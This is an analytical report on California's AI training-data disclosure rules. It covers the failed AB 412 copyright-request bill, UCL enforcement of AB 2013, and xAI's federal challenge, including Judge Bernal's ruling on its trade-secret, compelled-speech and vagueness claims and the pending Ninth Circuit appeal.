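AB 412, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that failed in August 2026, would have let copyright owners ask AI developers whether their works were in the training data. According to GovBuddy's *AB 412*, the last version would have required developers to put a request form on their websites. A copyright owner would prove her identity and give the registration number of her work. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies and send her a list of what it found. If it didn't respond, she could give it another 30 days to fix the problem and then sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was more. Each day of delay would count as a violation.

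Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited AB 2013's limits in arguing for another bill. They wrote that because AB 2013 requires only high-level summaries, a copyright owner can find out whether a specific work was used only by filing a lawsuit, which many artists can't afford. They gave the example of a little-known artist who sees an AI image resembling her own. To win a copyright case, she has to show that the developer had access to her work, but she has no way of knowing whether it did. The Concept Art Association, a sponsor of the newer bill, said it would also help developers, because they could reassure owners whose work they had not used.

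The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought compliance with AB 412 was practically impossible. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026) argued for the EFF that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works to check training data against, and that some owners register works without making a copy public. He also argued that large companies could hire compliance teams while small developers might give up, and that copyright owners already had good remedies in federal court.

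The final text partly addresses this, because developers would have had to search only for works that owners asked about, not identify every copyrighted work in advance. But a registration number doesn't contain the work, and owners did not have to supply a copy in a form suitable for training, so a developer could have had to search for a text or picture it had never seen. The point about federal remedies is weaker, because an author needs some reason to suspect infringement before she pays for a lawsuit.

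OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel in December 2025 that California shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He said that AI companies were working more closely with copyright holders and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press, though such contracts are little help to a novelist who doesn't have one.

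A coalition opposing the later bill argued that AB 2013 had made it unnecessary. Several members, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had also opposed AB 2013. The coalition warned that anyone who commented on a web page could become a plaintiff, though the bill covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings. Its more serious claim was that federal copyright law overrides the bill. Committee staff thought federal law did not expressly override it, but they could not predict whether a court would find an implied conflict.

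The Assembly passed AB 412 in May 2025 by 45 votes to 16, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Bauer-Kahan canceled the bill's first Senate hearing that July, which delayed it until 2026. Two Senate committees approved the bill in June 2026, by 6 to 2 and 12 to 0. On 3 August the Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, where bills await a decision on whether they advance, and on 13 August held it there. The two-year session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so supporters will need a new bill to try again.

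## Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit, December 2025 to November 2026

AB 2013 sets no penalty and gives nobody an express right to sue over a bad summary. California can still enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, including violations of almost any other law. The state could therefore sue a developer for posting no summary or for skipping some of the 12 items.

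### Who can sue, and for how much

Under the UCL, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The UCL doesn't define how to count violations, so the total depends on how the court counts them. If one missing summary is one violation, the maximum penalty is $2,500, which is negligible for a company like OpenAI. The maximum would be much larger if the court counted each day of delay or each Californian user as a violation.

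Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the violation. They can win an injunction or get their money back, but not penalties or damages. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book would struggle to sue, because she would have to show that the company's vague summary caused her such a loss. A subscriber might have a stronger case if she could show that she wouldn't have paid for a chatbot had its developer described the training data properly.

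The state Department of Justice has requested money from the UCL's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). There seems to have been no enforcement so far. On 30 November 2026 Popular AI still described a state action as something a developer "could face", and press reports on xAI's case mention neither a state action nor a private suit over a disclosure, though a small private suit might not have made the news.

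### xAI sues first

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline for posting summaries. On 16 January it asked the judge, Jesus Bernal, for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. The harm is easy to see if the law really requires companies to publish secrets, since winning the case afterwards wouldn't make them secret again. The dispute was mostly about whether xAI was likely to win.

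California replied that xAI had no standing to sue because it faced no real threat. Bernal disagreed, PPC Land reported, because xAI had posted only a limited summary and clearly didn't want to disclose more, and the state had declined to rule out action against it.

After a hearing on 23 February, Bernal ordered the state to file a further response. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports xAI's complaint that, even in this response, the state didn't properly tell the court whether it planned any enforcement. The state had good reason to avoid a clear answer. A promise not to sue would have undercut xAI's standing, but every other developer would also have taken it to mean that a thin summary was safe.

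Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March. He found that xAI was not likely to win on any of its three claims, which concerned trade secrets, compelled speech and vagueness.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI told the court that it guards the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets by having employees sign confidentiality terms and giving them access only to the datasets they need, for a limited time.

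xAI argued that publishing a secret doesn't merely reduce the owner's property but ends it, because the property consists of the power to keep others out. It also claimed to win under a more flexible test, from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the owner's expectations, the economic loss and the character of what the government did. xAI had begun developing models in early 2023, when state and federal law both protected trade secrets and nobody had introduced AB 2013. Rivals would benefit most from the disclosures, it added, because they have the skill to use them and ordinary consumers don't.

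The argument about expectations is weaker for xAI's later models. Newsom signed the law in September 2024, before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July. The Supreme Court found in *Monsanto* that the company could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted after the law plainly allowed disclosure. xAI could reply that Monsanto handed over its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas California offers AI developers nothing they didn't already have.

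California mainly argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's motion partly supports this. In it, xAI claims that the items on intellectual property, personal information, consumer information and data cleaning would take its secrets only if they require more than a "yes" or "no". That leaves the sources, purpose, size, types and licensing of the data in dispute.

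Bernal accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). For example, xAI wrote in its motion that many developers might train a model on courts' websites, while some might gain an advantage by using Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, but it didn't say that it had done so itself.

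According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It never specifically alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts in the Ninth Circuit require a company to separate its secrets from what everyone in the field knows. This requirement is fair even in a case about secrecy, because companies can ask to file sensitive details under seal.

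According to Popular AI, xAI argued on appeal that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data to gather. This is plausible if the summary has to name an obscure archive, but not if "publicly available web pages" is enough. So the takings claim depends heavily on how much detail the law requires.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, even when the speech is a statement of fact. A court may apply one of three tests to a disclosure law, and some are harder for the government to meet than others.

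| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Who used or proposed it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels or restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The speech is commercial | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
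| *Zauderer* (1985) | The law compels commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A substantial interest, and a requirement that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Groups supporting California |

xAI has a good precedent in *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a North Carolina law. The law made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they collected actually went to charity. This was a plain fact, and a useful one to donors, so it isn't enough for California to show that its 12 items are factual and useful. It also has to show that the speech is commercial. In *Riley* the disclosure was part of an appeal for charity, which the First Amendment fully protects, while an AB 2013 summary stands alone on a company's website and describes a product.

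The other important precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), brought by the social network Elon Musk also owns. Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* summarizes the California law at issue, which required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A district judge had treated the reports as commercial speech and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, because a company can't explain how it defines extremism without taking a position on a contested subject.

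xAI argued that AB 2013 likewise forces it to convey a message against its will. The comparison is rather weak for most of the 12 items, since the number of tokens in a dataset expresses no opinion about anything. Whether training on copyrighted books is legal is certainly controversial, but whether the data includes such books is a question of fact.

Bernal didn't start from the assumption that the disclosures were commercial. PPC Land reports that he relied on *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug-price reporting in Oregon. Under *Stolfi*, a law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. The usual signs of commercial speech are that it is an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive. These signs don't fit a statement that a company makes only because the law requires it. Bernal therefore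 considered what the disclosures were for, and found that they help people decide whether to use one AI model or another. On that basis he thought they were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. (PPC Land calls *Zauderer* the stricter test, but it is the more lenient one.)

xAI had a second reason for wanting strict scrutiny. It claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that this phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had lobbied for the bill, and not from the statute or a legislator. xAI also objected that the law exempts security, aviation and military systems, as if the state thought some ideas more deserving of secrecy than others. But those exemptions depend on what a system does, not on any opinion it expresses.

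xAI argued that the law should fail even under intermediate scrutiny because consumers care how well a model works, not what data it was trained on. It pointed to its model cards, which report test results, and objected that the law also covers old models that few people still use. Bernal thought it "strained credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training data. He was less sure that the law went no further than necessary, and said the evidence on this was still thin.

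This uncertainty probably explains the order's most quoted sentence: "Ultimately, Plaintiff has demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes it without saying which claim it concerned. PPC Land connects it with the First Amendment claim, on which xAI came closest to success. Bernal was explaining why xAI lost, since an injunction requires a likelihood of winning, which is more than a distinct possibility. Still, he evidently took the claim seriously.

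### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech. xAI said it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It also objected that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", that its list of items is open-ended, and that it's unclear which datasets count.

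Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He added that a list can give fair warning without being complete. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, but it hadn't alleged that it offered any, so he left that question for later.

His reply about "dataset" doesn't help much with "data point". Developers have since measured their data in both tokens and petabytes, which suggests the term is unclear. But a law can be unclear about a unit of measurement without being unconstitutional, and a developer that chose a reasonable unit and explained it would have a strong defense.

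The vagueness claim also fits poorly with the takings claim. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to be confident that it requires xAI to disclose its secrets. xAI answers that the uncertainty pushes careful companies to disclose too much, but the summaries posted in January give little sign that this happened.

Whenever California's lawyers assure a court that the law requires only high-level descriptions, they also make it harder to argue later that a developer's short summary is not detailed enough. They could still sue over an item that a developer left out altogether.

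### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court until the appeal is over. As a result, the parties aren't gathering the evidence that he found lacking, and the appeal judges are working from the same thin record.

In its opening brief in May, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). In its brief of 15 July, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI replied in September.

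Several groups filed amicus (friend-of-the-court) briefs for the state in July, while no comparable brief for xAI seems to have been reported. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. It gives examples of people who might need the summaries, such as parents worried that a child's chatbot was trained on illegal images. It argues that the burden is light because xAI and its rivals already publish model cards. It also notes that an application for a stay was pending in *Stolfi*, so the decision Bernal relied on may not be final.

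The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, also supported California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its account of the case, the institute argues for a relaxed First Amendment test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, and says the burden on xAI's speech doesn't appear to be undue. It asked the court to affirm Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim but took no position on the trade-secret and vagueness claims.

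A third brief, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another association and a group of AI researchers, bears on xAI's claim that consumers should judge a model by its performance. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well on a test partly because the questions were in its training data. Contamination is a good reason not to rely on test scores alone, but a high-level summary of the training data would rarely reveal it.

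The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is hard for the state to answer, because almost any fact about a company might help some customer decide whether to buy from it. If usefulness to buyers were enough, California could ask for source code or employees' salaries. The state's best answer is probably that even if the speech is commercial, both of the easier tests still limit how much a law can demand. A judge's question at a hearing is a poor guide to her vote, and the court had published no decision by 28 November.

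### What the ruling can decide

The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary protection. If the Ninth Circuit affirms, the duty to publish stays in force and the case goes back to Bernal, where xAI can try again with specific evidence about its datasets. If the Ninth Circuit reverses, it could order an injunction or tell Bernal to reconsider under a stricter test.

A ruling for xAI would affect other developers differently depending on its grounds. xAI's speech and takings claims challenge the law only as it applies to xAI, while its vagueness claim also challenges the law as a whole. Even so, a holding that AB 2013 is subject to strict scrutiny would be a precedent for any other developer that sued in the Ninth Circuit. The injunction that xAI requested would bind Bonta and his employees, agents and successors, so it wouldn't obviously stop a private plaintiff from suing under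 the UCL.

The ruling also can't settle whether any company's summary satisfies AB 2013. To decide the constitutional claims, the judges may have to say roughly what they think "high-level" means, but California's courts have final authority over the meaning of a California statute.

Congress could make the dispute irrelevant by overriding AB 2013. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill might cover AB 2013 because AB 2013 concerns training data, though California could argue that its law regulates what developers tell the public rather than how they build models.

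In August the US Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither of these moves was aimed specifically at AB 2013, which was still in force at the end of November.
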